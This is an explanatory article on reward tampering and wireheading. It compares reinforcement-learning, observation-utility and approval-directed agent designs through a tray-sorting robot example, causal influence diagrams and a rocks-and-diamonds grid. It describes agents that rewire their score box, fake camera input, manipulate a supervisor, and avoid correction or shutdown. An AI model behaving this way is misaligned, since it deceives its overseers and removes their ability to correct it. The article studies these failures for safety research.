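# Stable pointers to value: reinforcement-learning, observation-utility and approval-directed agents compared

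## The problem and the three designs

A stable pointer to value is a part of an artificial agent's design that sets the agent's goal and that the agent has no reason to redirect. The phrase comes from Abram Demski, who worked on the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote two posts about it, in 2017 and 2018. When people cannot fully specify what they want from a machine, it must take its goal from a stand-in for their wishes, such as a score, a learned model or a person's judgement. It may be easier for a capable machine to alter the stand-in than to do the work. The second post, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), sorts the ways of building such a machine into three designs: agents that maximise the reward they predict, agents that judge plans by their current utility function, and agents that take the action an overseer approves of.

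### Agents and their evaluators

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe the policy as the core of a reinforcement-learning agent, since the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the agent also receives a *reward signal*, a single number at each time step, and its sole objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. A designer who wants a program to leave a maze quickly might set the reward at minus 1 for every step and plus 100 at the exit. The policy that takes the shortest way out then collects the most reward.

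A *utility function* also turns events into numbers, but a planning agent can apply it to each future it predicts, before anything has happened. It assigns a value to a whole course of events. A reward, by contrast, is a score that the agent has to receive. Whatever produces that score, whether a program, a learned model or a person with a button, is the *evaluator*.

The usual mathematics of RL assumes that the designer can attach a reward to every state of the world so that the best-rewarded behaviour is also the behaviour people want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) question that assumption in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They separate the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task, from the *observed* reward, which is the number the agent receives. A physical process produces the observed reward. It typically includes a program that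 computes the score, sensors that supply the program with data, and perhaps a channel through which users correct the program. The program usually runs on an ordinary computer nearby, and nothing in the mathematics prevents an agent with arms or network access from reaching it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the same point with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it. Most theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. A warehouse robot and the machine that scores it are both in Emmy's position. They are part of the same environment, so the robot's actions can affect either of them. The same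 may be true even in a video game. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set the score directly.

*Tampering*, or *wireheading*, means changing the evaluator, its inputs or the feedback that trains it, so that the score rises without the agent doing the task. The name *wireheading* alludes to experiments in which a wire delivers current straight to the brain's pleasure centre. Tampering is narrower than reward hacking or specification gaming, which covers any unintended way of scoring well. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every speck of dust it picks up might empty its bag on the floor to pick the dust up again. This exploits a bad rule but isn't tampering, because the rule and the sensors still work as the designer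 built them. The robot would be tampering if it edited the points counter.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *incentive* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the score that the agent maximises. An agent may have an incentive to tamper but not do so because it is too limited to notice the incentive. The problem can therefore stay hidden in weak systems and appear in strong ones with the same design.

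### The three designs

In Demski's comparison, a *reinforcement-learning agent* predicts the reward it will receive and picks the actions that maximise the predicted reward. Demski includes in this category the standard RL frameworks and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and maximises reward in it. A reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to take over the system that supplies its reward.

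An *observation-utility agent* also predicts the futures its plans would bring about, but it scores them with its current utility function instead of predicting what its evaluator will later report. This function can represent uncertainty about what people want, and the agent can learn more about that over time.

An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that its overseer would rate highest. The overseer is a person, possibly with helpers. The agent evaluates each action separately and does not plan ahead to maximise its total approval.

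The label "reinforcement learning" has several uses. Everitt and colleagues apply it to any agent that optimises a reward signal, and some writers also apply it to observation-utility agents. Engineers use it for a training method. The network this method produces, the *trained policy*, may or may not predict reward and plan for it, because training only favours whatever computations score well. Claims about the reinforcement-learning agent in Demski's sense therefore do not automatically apply to every network trained with RL.

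All three designs are older than the comparison. Daniel Dewey introduced the name "observation-utility maximizer" in *Learning What to Value* (2011), a conference paper which argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Dewey credited the underlying trick to work by Nick Hay in 2005. Paul Christiano proposed approval direction in 2014, in an essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A companion piece, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, gives the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action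 upon reflection.

Demski's first post, which he worked out with Scott Garrabrant in 2017, compared these proposals under the heading of stable pointers, and the 2018 post sorted them into the three categories above. In 2019, Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors formalized the observation-utility idea in detail, calling it "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. Steven Byrnes (2026) revived the comparison in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, for readers who doubt the training schemes that Christiano had attached to approval direction but may still find the design worth keeping.

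### Using a utility function and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Paris is a city" uses the name to talk about the place, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name itself. Demski and Garrabrant tentatively suggest in a footnote that wireheading may be a case of confusing the two.

An agent might have a utility module and the goal of maximising whatever that module outputs. Because the goal refers to the module, the agent can achieve it completely by replacing the module with one that always outputs the largest possible number. A second agent might instead use its current module to score each predicted future, then pick the plan with the highest score. It would also use the current module to score futures in which somebody has replaced the module, and those futures would score low if the useful work in them had stopped.

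Demski thinks the difference has a large effect, though in code it might only be which copy of a function a program calls. A designer who keeps the reward-predicting agent has to penalise each form of interference separately and cannot list them all beforehand, particularly if the agent keeps learning while the evaluator stays the same. Changing the design makes that list unnecessary. According to Demski, however, designers then have to patch problems again at a higher level, where the questions are more important.

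An agent can judge plans only by what it has. A designer can install a utility function in a machine, and Demski calls tampering with such a function the *easy problem of wireheading*. The *hard problem of wireheading* concerns a source of value that the designer cannot install, such as a person. If the installed function amounts to "do what the human likes", something in it must define how much the human likes a plan, and Demski observes that the agent can usually manipulate that quantity. The agent then has a reason to manipulate the human, even though its function is intact. "Easy" and "hard" rank the two problems for an idealised planner and do not imply that engineers can already rule out the easy one in a trained network.

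Approval direction tries to apply the observation-utility remedy to human evaluation. According to Byrnes, an agent that maximises the output of a utility function will edit the function, and the remedy is to have the current function evaluate the plan to edit it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a human's evaluation will deceive or manipulate the human, and the remedy is to have the human evaluate the plan to brainwash them before it is carried out. Demski's summary, however, emphasises rating individual actions rather than planning for approval overall. The two descriptions often agree, but an overseer who judges one step may not see the plan it belongs to. A person also could not inspect every option that a fast machine considers, so a working version would need a learned substitute for the overseer, which might be wrong.

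Demski and Garrabrant ask for a stable pointer, meaning an indirect reference to human values that does not encourage the agent to hack the place where those values are located. The reference has to be indirect because the values are not available for direct optimisation. They do not claim that the distinction between use and mention shows how to solve the hard problem.

### A robot that sorts trays

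This example and its numbers are invented. A robot in a warehouse sorts trays. A camera films the bench and sends its picture to a score box, a small computer that counts the sorted trays in the picture. At the end of the shift, a supervisor rates the robot from 0 to 100. The warehouse's operators want sorted trays, and they use the camera, the score box and the supervisor to check whether they are getting them.

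The robot can choose among four plans. It can do the work, rewire the score box, hold a faked picture in front of the camera, or sort a few trays and spend the rest of the shift persuading the supervisor that empty trays are fine. The faked picture leaves the score box working but feeds it false data.

| Plan | Trays sorted | Trays shown on camera | Box reading afterwards | Supervisor's rating afterwards | Supervisor's rating now, told the whole plan |
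|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Rewire the box | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Fake the camera picture | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Persuade the supervisor that empty trays are fine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 90 | 5 |

The last two columns give the same supervisor's ratings at different times. The rating afterwards is the one the supervisor gives at the end of the shift, with whatever beliefs the robot's conduct has produced. The rating now is the one the supervisor would give before the shift, after hearing a complete and honest description of the plan. For simplicity, each plan counts as a single action. Each design uses a different column.

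### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has built any of the three designs in pure form. AIXI is not computable, and Arthur would need an estimate of what Hugh would think of every action after long reflection. Evidence about the designs comes from systems that resemble them to varying degrees.

Most of the case rests on argument and proof about idealised planners. Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, the events those decisions may affect, and the scores the agent maximises. However capable the agent becomes, it can have an incentive to influence an event only if that event lies on a directed path from a decision to a score. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because one event may be able to affect another and still leave it unchanged. The proof also doesn't cover anything the diagram omits, such as a cable in the real warehouse.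 Everitt and colleagues consider only the objective that the designer sets, and leave aside the possibility that training produces a network with some other objective of its own.

Small simulated worlds come closest to the designs as written. Everitt and colleagues use a grid of squares in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A programmer can make the reward function an object that the agent can alter, then run different designs in the same grid and count how often each one alters it. This can show whether a learning algorithm finds the tampering that the argument predicts. But the programmer has put the opportunity to tamper there, usually within a few moves of the agent, so the result gives little idea of how readily a machine would discover one in a larger world.

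Language models are much closer to the systems people use, but further from the designs. An experimenter who trains a model on a score it can corrupt is studying a trained policy. If the model corrupts the score, this kind of training can produce tampering, whether or not the model plans for reward. If it does not, the cause may be the training design, a lack of skill, or that the model never tried corrupting the score and so was never rewarded for it.

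Observations of deployed systems and people lack experimental controls, so they can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but seldom why. Byrnes argues that people are especially relevant to the comparison because many would refuse a wire to the brain's pleasure centre, much as an observation-utility agent would, and a person who takes pride in honesty may refuse to win an admired friend's approval by a trick, even one certain to succeed. If some people sometimes behave like this, such motives are compatible with general intelligence. Byrnes does not claim to know how to build them into a machine.

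## Theory: why an agent that predicts reward will tamper with it

### What the planner maximises

A reinforcement-learning agent in Demski's sense chooses the policy that promises the most reward in total. Write R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₘ for the numbers it will receive at successive time steps. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ | π],

which is the average of that sum over everything the agent thinks might happen if it follows π. Sorted trays do not appear in the formula. They influence the robot's choice only through their effect on the numbers.

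AIXI is the idealised case. It starts without knowing what world it is in, so it treats every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far as a hypothesis about the environment. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. For each possible sequence of actions, AIXI averages the reward that these programs predict, then takes the first action of the best sequence. When the next observation and reward arrive, it discards the programs that disagree with them and repeats the calculation. Theorists use AIXI because it has unlimited computing power, so a lack of intelligence can't explain any tampering. The essay *Universal agents and utility functions* describes it as watching bars on a screen and raising them by any means available, with no way to tie the bars to a pattern in the world.

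An agent with this objective and an accurate model of the world has an incentive to tamper with its reward. If the tray-sorting robot's model contains only the rule that sorted trays bring points, it will predict the wrong reward whenever the camera fogs up or the score box crashes. A model that includes the camera, the box and the cable between them predicts better. It also lets the robot work out how each possible action would change the box's output, and some actions control that output directly. The planner ranks every plan by its predicted box reading. Rewiring the box ranks highest, with a reading of 100 against 10 for sorting trays, so the robot rewires it. The robot has made no mistake in its reasoning. It may correctly predict that no trays will be sorted, but its objective gives that fact no weight.

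### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows the same incentive without numbers. Everitt and colleagues use a square for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a score it maximises, and a circle for anything else that can vary, such as the state of the bench. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

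In the warehouse, let A₁ be the robot's first action, S₂ the state of the bench afterwards, Θ₂ the program in the score box afterwards, and R₂ the reward. The box applies its program to the bench, so R₂ depends on both S₂ and Θ₂. Two chains of arrows lead from the action to the reward:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂: the robot changes the bench, and the box counts the result.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂: the robot changes the program, and the box reports whatever the new program gives.

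The warehouse's operators benefit from the state of the bench and rarely care about the program for its own sake. They want the robot to earn reward only by changing the bench, but the standard objective adds up reward however it comes about.

The reader finds possible incentives by following the arrows forward from the decision. If the box is in a vault that the robot's actions cannot affect, there is no arrow from A₁ to Θ₂, and the robot has no incentive to change the program. But an arrow does not prove that there is an incentive, since the robot's arm might reach the box and still be unable to change the program because it is in read-only memory. So Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard RL agent *may* have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. They note one exception, a function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. If the box always reads 100, the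 robot gains nothing by rewiring it, though it also has no reason to sort trays.

Another rule covers variables that affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only possible incentive with such a variable is to make it more informative about something else. For example, if a gauge on the wall affects the robot's reward only because the robot reads it before deciding what to do, the robot might clean the gauge, but it would gain nothing by forcing the needle to a favorable reading.

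The diagram also depends on a label that people supply. In the usual mathematics of RL, the program in the box is another part of the environment, and setting it to 100 is another way to reach a rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering in such a model until someone specifies which part of the environment counts as the reward function and what the agent is supposed to leave alone. AIXI has no such specification, so it treats the box the same way it treats the bench.

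### The arguments of 2011

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey objected that a reinforcement learner can compare futures only by the rewards they contain. He accepted that such an agent might learn to serve human goals where doing so brings high reward, but he did not think this could last once the agent was as intelligent as a person.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled closely on AIXI but gave them a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs to anything it chooses. They also made the agent's code part of the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it, and called this condition mortality. Such an agent, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, is inside the world it acts on.

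The paper compares agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. Ring and Orseau found that under reasonable circumstances the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. A plausible explanation is that the delusion box lets the agent receive the maximum reward at every step, whatever happens outside. Only an interruption can lower its total reward, so its remaining choices all concern avoiding interruptions, including being switched off by a person, even though no designer gave it a goal of survival. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as Ring and Orseau expected.

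Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, reads this as a demonstration that RL agents will choose to wirehead. He compares it to the original wireheading experiment of 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to switch on the current. He considers the comparison exact only for RL agents, because other agents have no reward signal corresponding to the current. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so escape whatever its users tried to teach it through that channel.

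### Why past rewards cannot rule out tampering

A learning agent has to find out where its reward comes from, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider what it could conclude. People send a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and they leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent might adopt the *distal* hypothesis, that reward depends on the distant thing people care about, such as sorted trays, or the *proximal* hypothesis, that reward depends on the physical signal itself, the number that leaves the box. While the box works properly, both hypotheses always predict the same reward, so no amount of experience under those conditions would show the agent which one is right.

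The robot can separate the two hypotheses only by interfering with the box. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the proximal hypothesis. Using the invented tray numbers, rewiring earns 100 if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if the distal one is, so it earns 100*p* on average. Work earns 10 either way. For a single shift, rewiring is therefore the better bet once *p* exceeds 0.1.

Suppose the robot has *N* shifts ahead and nobody punishes a failed attempt at rewiring. It can then try once and go back to work if the attempt fails. The robot loses 10 points by trying if the distal hypothesis is true, and gains 90 points in every shift if the proximal hypothesis is true. Trying is worthwhile when 90*pN* is greater than 10(1 − *p*). With a hundred shifts ahead, a probability of about 0.0011 is enough. A robot that plans far ahead therefore has reason to test a hypothesis it considers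 very unlikely.

Cohen and colleagues rest their conclusion on six assumptions about advanced agents. Cohen later discussed in an essay how each of them might fail.

| Assumption about the agent | A case in which it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does | The agent never considers where its reward comes from |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | The agent is extremely cautious, or its training keeps it close to human behaviour |
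| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | The agent has only ever seen chess boards |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | The agent plans only for the short term, or has stopped learning |
| Given a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably achieve whatever no theoretical argument rules out | The agent is in a sealed room with its operator until the task ends |
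| It can beat a weaker player at any game that is possible to win | Nobody ever builds an agent this capable |

The assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and testing concern whether the agent would choose to interfere with its reward. The other two concern whether it would succeed against people who tried to stop it. These two matter most for the paper's larger conclusion that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food (summarised in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*). A robot would need far less ability to tamper with a score box on its own bench.

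The chess example shows how much the assumption about bias depends on the setting. If an agent has seen only chess positions, the distal hypothesis, "winning brings reward", is much shorter than the proximal one, "a computer on a planet called Earth simulates chess, and a memory cell in that computer brings reward". An agent that favours short hypotheses, as AIXI does, would strongly favour the distal one. But an agent with a job in the real world already needs a model that contains computers and people, so the proximal hypothesis takes few extra bits. Cohen expects most economically useful agents to be in this position. He gave a 10 per cent chance that, if builders ignored the argument, every dangerously advanced agent would happen to break at least one of the assumptions. He meant this figure to be generous to optimists, but it is his own judgement and no experiment supports it.

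### Why penalties do not solve the problem

A designer might make the box subtract 100 points for rewiring. The reading for that plan then drops to 0, and the faked camera picture, at 40, becomes the best plan. If the designer penalises that too, the robot does the work for its 10 points, but only because the table lists just four plans. The penalty is also part of the box's program, so a robot that can rewrite that program can delete the penalty.

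Training on examples has a related weakness. A designer could stage opportunities to interfere with the circuitry and reward the agent for leaving it alone, but Demski observed, in a discussion under his own post on stable pointers, that such training would still leave the agent free to manipulate people. If a supervisor punishes every attempt at rewiring that they notice, the examples also fit two hypotheses equally well: that rewiring is bad, and that getting caught is bad. Collecting more rewards of the same kind doesn't help, because rewired circuitry errs in the same direction every time, whereas random errors in a score tend to cancel over many readings.

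Cohen raises a similar objection to having a person check each action of an agent that still plans for reward. The agent would still gain just as much by controlling its reward. The check only restricts it to plans whose individual steps look harmless, and a plan to gain control over people would probably have to look harmless anyway.

Protecting the evaluator perfectly would not make its rule correct. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically repair the objective, but they argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective defined by consequences will tend to cause a catastrophe. Their argument concerns misspecified objectives in general, so it would apply even if nobody could tamper with the score.

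### Turner's objection

The arguments so far concern an agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner denies that RL training generally produces such an agent. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. He expects trained networks to pursue other things, because the learning algorithm uses reward to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This works even if the network does not represent reward.

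In Turner's example, a person trains a machine by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, which recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later, the machine learns that the button exists and that pressing it would strengthen whatever it had just done. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has given it a tendency to clear rubbish, and if it made itself care about the button, less rubbish would end up in the bin. He compares the fear that a network will fixate on reward to a fear that it will fixate on blue walls because it trained in a blue room.

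One reply is that training selects for networks that get high reward, and these should be the ones that aim at it. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise it. Training also selects just as strongly for networks that aim at anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, a network that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks the conditions of these proofs fail in the real world. A machine that tried every action at least once, as the proofs require, would soon destroy itself, so designers will not let machines do this.

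Turner concedes that AIXI would kill its users and wirehead forever unless its reward were constant. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly without building a separate model of the world to plan with.

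Cohen challenged the objection with a thought experiment in which an agent keeps encountering unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times. To do well, the agent has to treat the score as evidence, form ideas about what raises it, test them and act on the results. Cohen calls this deliberate optimisation of reward, and expects an agent that has found the strategy useful in games to try it elsewhere. A critic replied that a monk may predict that narcotics would feel better than meditation and still refuse them, because they would change what he cares about. Cohen's example is a good argument that some tasks require an agent to model its reward, but a less convincing one that the agent would then tamper with the machine that keeps the score.

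### The exchange between Demski and Turner

Turner raised the objection in comments on Demski's post about stable pointers. He wrote that both the easy and the hard problem of wireheading rest on a misunderstanding of RL, and that designers should ask which rewards will build good values into a network instead of searching for a framework that makes human judgement safe to maximise.

Demski agreed that Dewey was wrong to suggest that RL agents by definition try to seize their reward, but he gave a different reason for concern. Training penalises some models more than others, but no feedback can penalise a model for correctly tracking the source of that feedback. If two models are equally competent, the one that accurately represents the process producing the rewards will always predict them at least as well as the one that represents the intended task. So a designer who relies on reward alone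 cannot train away the interpretation of reward that leads to tampering.

Turner replied that the order of training may matter more than what is rewarded. If a machine comes to value diamonds before it learns anything about its training, and then does its tasks well for that reason, the training algorithm may have almost nothing left to correct, and a goal of getting reward would receive too little reinforcement to grow. Demski disagreed, with low confidence. He suspected that large networks come closer to having all the hypotheses present from the beginning, so that the order of the evidence has little effect, and he thought this more likely for language models than for RL. Turner thought this argument proved too much, because a machine that already cares about diamonds could set its own learning rate to zero when it discovers the training process, and no later reward would change it. Demski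 accepted that designers might avoid some failures by fixing certain values before a system can model its own training, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools for this.

Demski and Turner were partly talking about different things. Demski's argument is strongest for a component that training rewards for predicting reward accurately, because training then favours the more accurate model of the evaluator. Turner's is strongest for a network that training rewards only for its actions, since many different motives can produce the same actions. Even in Demski's case, the pressure to tamper comes from the network tampering during training and scoring well as a result, not from the lack of a penalty alone.

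In a follow-up about the reward hacking of 2025, Turner wrote that he now considers direct optimisation of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a network would learn about reward only after forming other goals. But a language model is trained on text about reward before RL begins, so it may already produce thoughts about reward that RL can strengthen. It may also have learned from that text to predict that clever AI systems will seek reward.

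Turner still maintains that most observed reward hacking is specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, and he cites the rarity of tampering in an Anthropic experiment as support. He predicts that standard RL will not produce a reward optimiser unless somebody trains or instructs the system to be one. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. He argues that a model's written reasoning would not settle the matter, because a phrase such as "to get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well". Some critics go further than his concession and hold that today's language models do optimise reward and hack it for that reason.

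### Which agents the argument covers

The argument applies fully to a planner that ranks its options by predicted reward, has an accurate model of the evaluator, and can affect that evaluator through an action it can discover. AIXI meets these conditions in any world where it can affect its evaluator. So would an engineered system that searched for plans using a learned model of its own reward signal while working in the environment that produces the signal. A chess program that searches only through legal moves does not meet them, since no legal move can alter the rule for winning. A planner that cares only about the next few moments has less reason to tamper, because it has little time to make up for the reward it loses while finding out how.

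The argument applies to a trained policy only if the policy has learned to plan for reward. Model-free training doesn't rule that out, because the algorithm could produce a network that has learned to model reward. It also matters whether learning continues. The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the metric that shapes it in training. If training ends before deployment, the deployed agent only chooses actions. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, acts while the metric is still shaping it, and it can still influence the reward channel.

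An agent that does not value reward may also have a reason to control that channel. Turner's essay includes a remark by his collaborator Quintin Pope that a machine would probably want control of the button, if only to prevent updates to its values that it would not endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. In either case, the warehouse's operators would lose their means of correcting the robot.

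## Theory: judging plans by the present utility function

### The change in the formula

An observation-utility agent has no incentive to rewire the score box, although its objective differs from that of a reward-predicting agent by only one index. Let Θₜ be the program in the box at time *t*, and let R(Sₜ; Θₜ) be the score this program gives to Sₜ, the state of the bench at that time. At time *k*, a robot that predicts its reward picks the plan with the highest expected value of

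R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

Each future state gets its score from whatever program the box will contain by then. An observation-utility robot instead picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Now the program in the box at the moment of choice, Θₖ, scores every future state. The two sums are equal if the program never changes, so the robots can score a plan differently only if the program changes during it.

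In the tray-sorting example, the rewired box would read 100. The observation-utility robot can predict that reading, but its objective doesn't use it. Instead, the robot predicts that the camera would show a bench with no sorted trays after the rewiring, and it runs the present program on that picture, which gives a score of 0. Work scores 10 and persuading the supervisor scores 3, so rewiring is no longer worth doing. The faked picture still scores 40, because the present program takes its data from the camera and the new index doesn't correct false data.

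In the causal influence diagram, the change removes the arrow from the later program Θ₂ to the reward R₂, because the observation-utility robot scores the second state with Θ₁. The robot might still score better if Θ₁ gave higher scores, but its action cannot change Θ₁, which was in the box before the robot chose that action.

To plan like this, the robot must be able to run the present program on situations that have not happened. It can do this with a computer program, which it can run as often as it needs to, but it can't do this with the supervisor, so the new index solves only the easy problem of wireheading. The robot also needs a model of the world to supply the imagined situations. A network produced by model-free training may have no such model and may never run the reward function, so the formula does not predict what that network would do given a chance to tamper.

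### Origins and two meanings of the name

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in his 2007 work on *Gödel machines*. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. If the proof could count rewards issued by the rewritten function, the machine could justify replacing the function with one that always returns the maximum reward. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the machine score simulated futures with its current reward function.

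The bibliography of *Learning What to Value* dates Nick Hay's *Optimal Agents* to 2007, two years after the work that Dewey credited with the idea. Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna published their paper on current-RF optimization in 2019 and revised it in 2021.

Dewey uses "observation-utility" to describe what the utility function takes as input, which is the interaction history, the full record of what the agent has done and observed. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski instead uses the term to describe which utility function the agent judges plans with.

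An agent can fit Dewey's description but not Demski's. Suppose a robot's reward function takes the complete history as input and gives a low score to any history that contains tampering. If the robot predicts the rewards it will receive, it can still gain by replacing that function, because the original will no longer determine its rewards. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that history-based rewards do not in general prevent tampering with the reward function.

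An agent that judges every plan by its present utility function can still rewire the box. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) treats ordinary RL as a special case of maximising utility over histories, in which the utility is the last reward received. A robot with this utility function would keep using it unaltered. But the function takes the box's reading as data, so a plan that makes the box read 100 scores 100. Judging plans by the present function protects only what the designer has put inside that function. In the tray example, the function must contain the scoring program and must not take the number on the box as input.

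Any policy maximises some utility function over histories, for example one that gives its highest value whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have taken. An observer therefore learns little about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it has such a function.

The 2021 paper adds to the confusion by using "RL agent" broadly enough to include agents that optimise the rewards their present function would assign. One paper may therefore claim that RL agents tamper while another describes RL agents with no incentive to tamper, and both can be correct.

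### Planning around changes or ignoring them

Users may update the program in the box even if the robot leaves it alone. The robot chooses each action by the program in place at the time, so if the new program conflicts with the old one, it may spend a morning sorting trays by colour and an afternoon undoing that work to sort them by size. Decision theorists call such behaviour *time-inconsistent*.

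The designer must decide what the robot should assume about its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish "TI-considering" from "TI-ignoring" agents, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. More plainly, the agents are *change-considering* and *change-ignoring*.

A change-considering agent predicts that it will later act on whatever function it has then. It judges the results by its present function, so it has a reason to care which function that will be. The diagram contains the path

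A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃,

in which the first action affects the later program, the later program determines the second action, and that action changes the bench. The program Θ₁ still scores the bench at the end. The safest way to make the second action score well by Θ₁ is to ensure that Θ₂ recommends the same things as Θ₁. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would want to preserve their goals for this reason.

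A change-ignoring agent plans as if its present utility function will govern all its later actions and it will never observe a later function. In its plan, the second action does not depend on Θ₂. This breaks the path, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the program. In reality, the new program takes over as soon as somebody installs it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same method in 2016 to design agents that would not resist interruption.

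The change-ignoring agent need not hold any false beliefs. It may know that an update will arrive at noon, but its objective is to choose the action that would be best if the update were not coming. Similarly, a person can work out the best move in a game they know they will have to abandon.

The 2021 paper cites analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA may be naturally change-considering and Q-learning naturally change-ignoring. SARSA estimates an action's value using the next action the agent actually takes, so its estimates can reflect later changes in behaviour. Q-learning uses the next action that looks best by its current estimates, whether or not the agent will take it.

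### Rocks and diamonds

A version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid makes the difference visible. Two numbers, Θ_rock and Θ_diamond, make up the reward function, and the agent's reward at each step is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each number has its own tile on the grid and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets Θ_rock to −1 and Θ_diamond to +1, the intended values. At the start, the function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The user expects the agent neither to avoid the user tile nor to step on the number tiles.

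Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each type would do. The scores in the table assume, for illustration, one diamond and two rocks, all of which fit in the goal area. The intended reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks.

| Agent | What happens to the function | What it gathers | Reward it observes per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
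| Standard RL agent | The agent sets both numbers to +1 | Rocks and diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Change-considering agent | The agent avoids the user and both number tiles | Rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Change-ignoring agent | The user corrects it | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard RL agent tampers because it predicts the reward under each possible function and would get the most from one that rewards everything. The change-considering agent never tampers with the function, yet with these numbers it does worse by the user's standard than the agent that does. It predicts that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds, which its present function values at −1. So it avoids the user and collects rocks for as long as it runs.

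The change-ignoring agent also plans to gather rocks at first. Because of a wall beside its first square, the direct route crosses the user tile, and the agent's objective gives it no reason to take a detour. When it steps on the tile, the user corrects its utility function and the agent replans using the corrected version. If it had already pushed a rock into the goal area, it would now have a reason to push the rock out.

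The agent never sought this correction. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the same agent would keep gathering rocks, because it has no incentive to reach the user either. Its good result therefore depends partly on the layout. These conclusions are also about optimal planners, and do not show what a learning algorithm would do after limited training in the same grid.

### Assumptions behind the result

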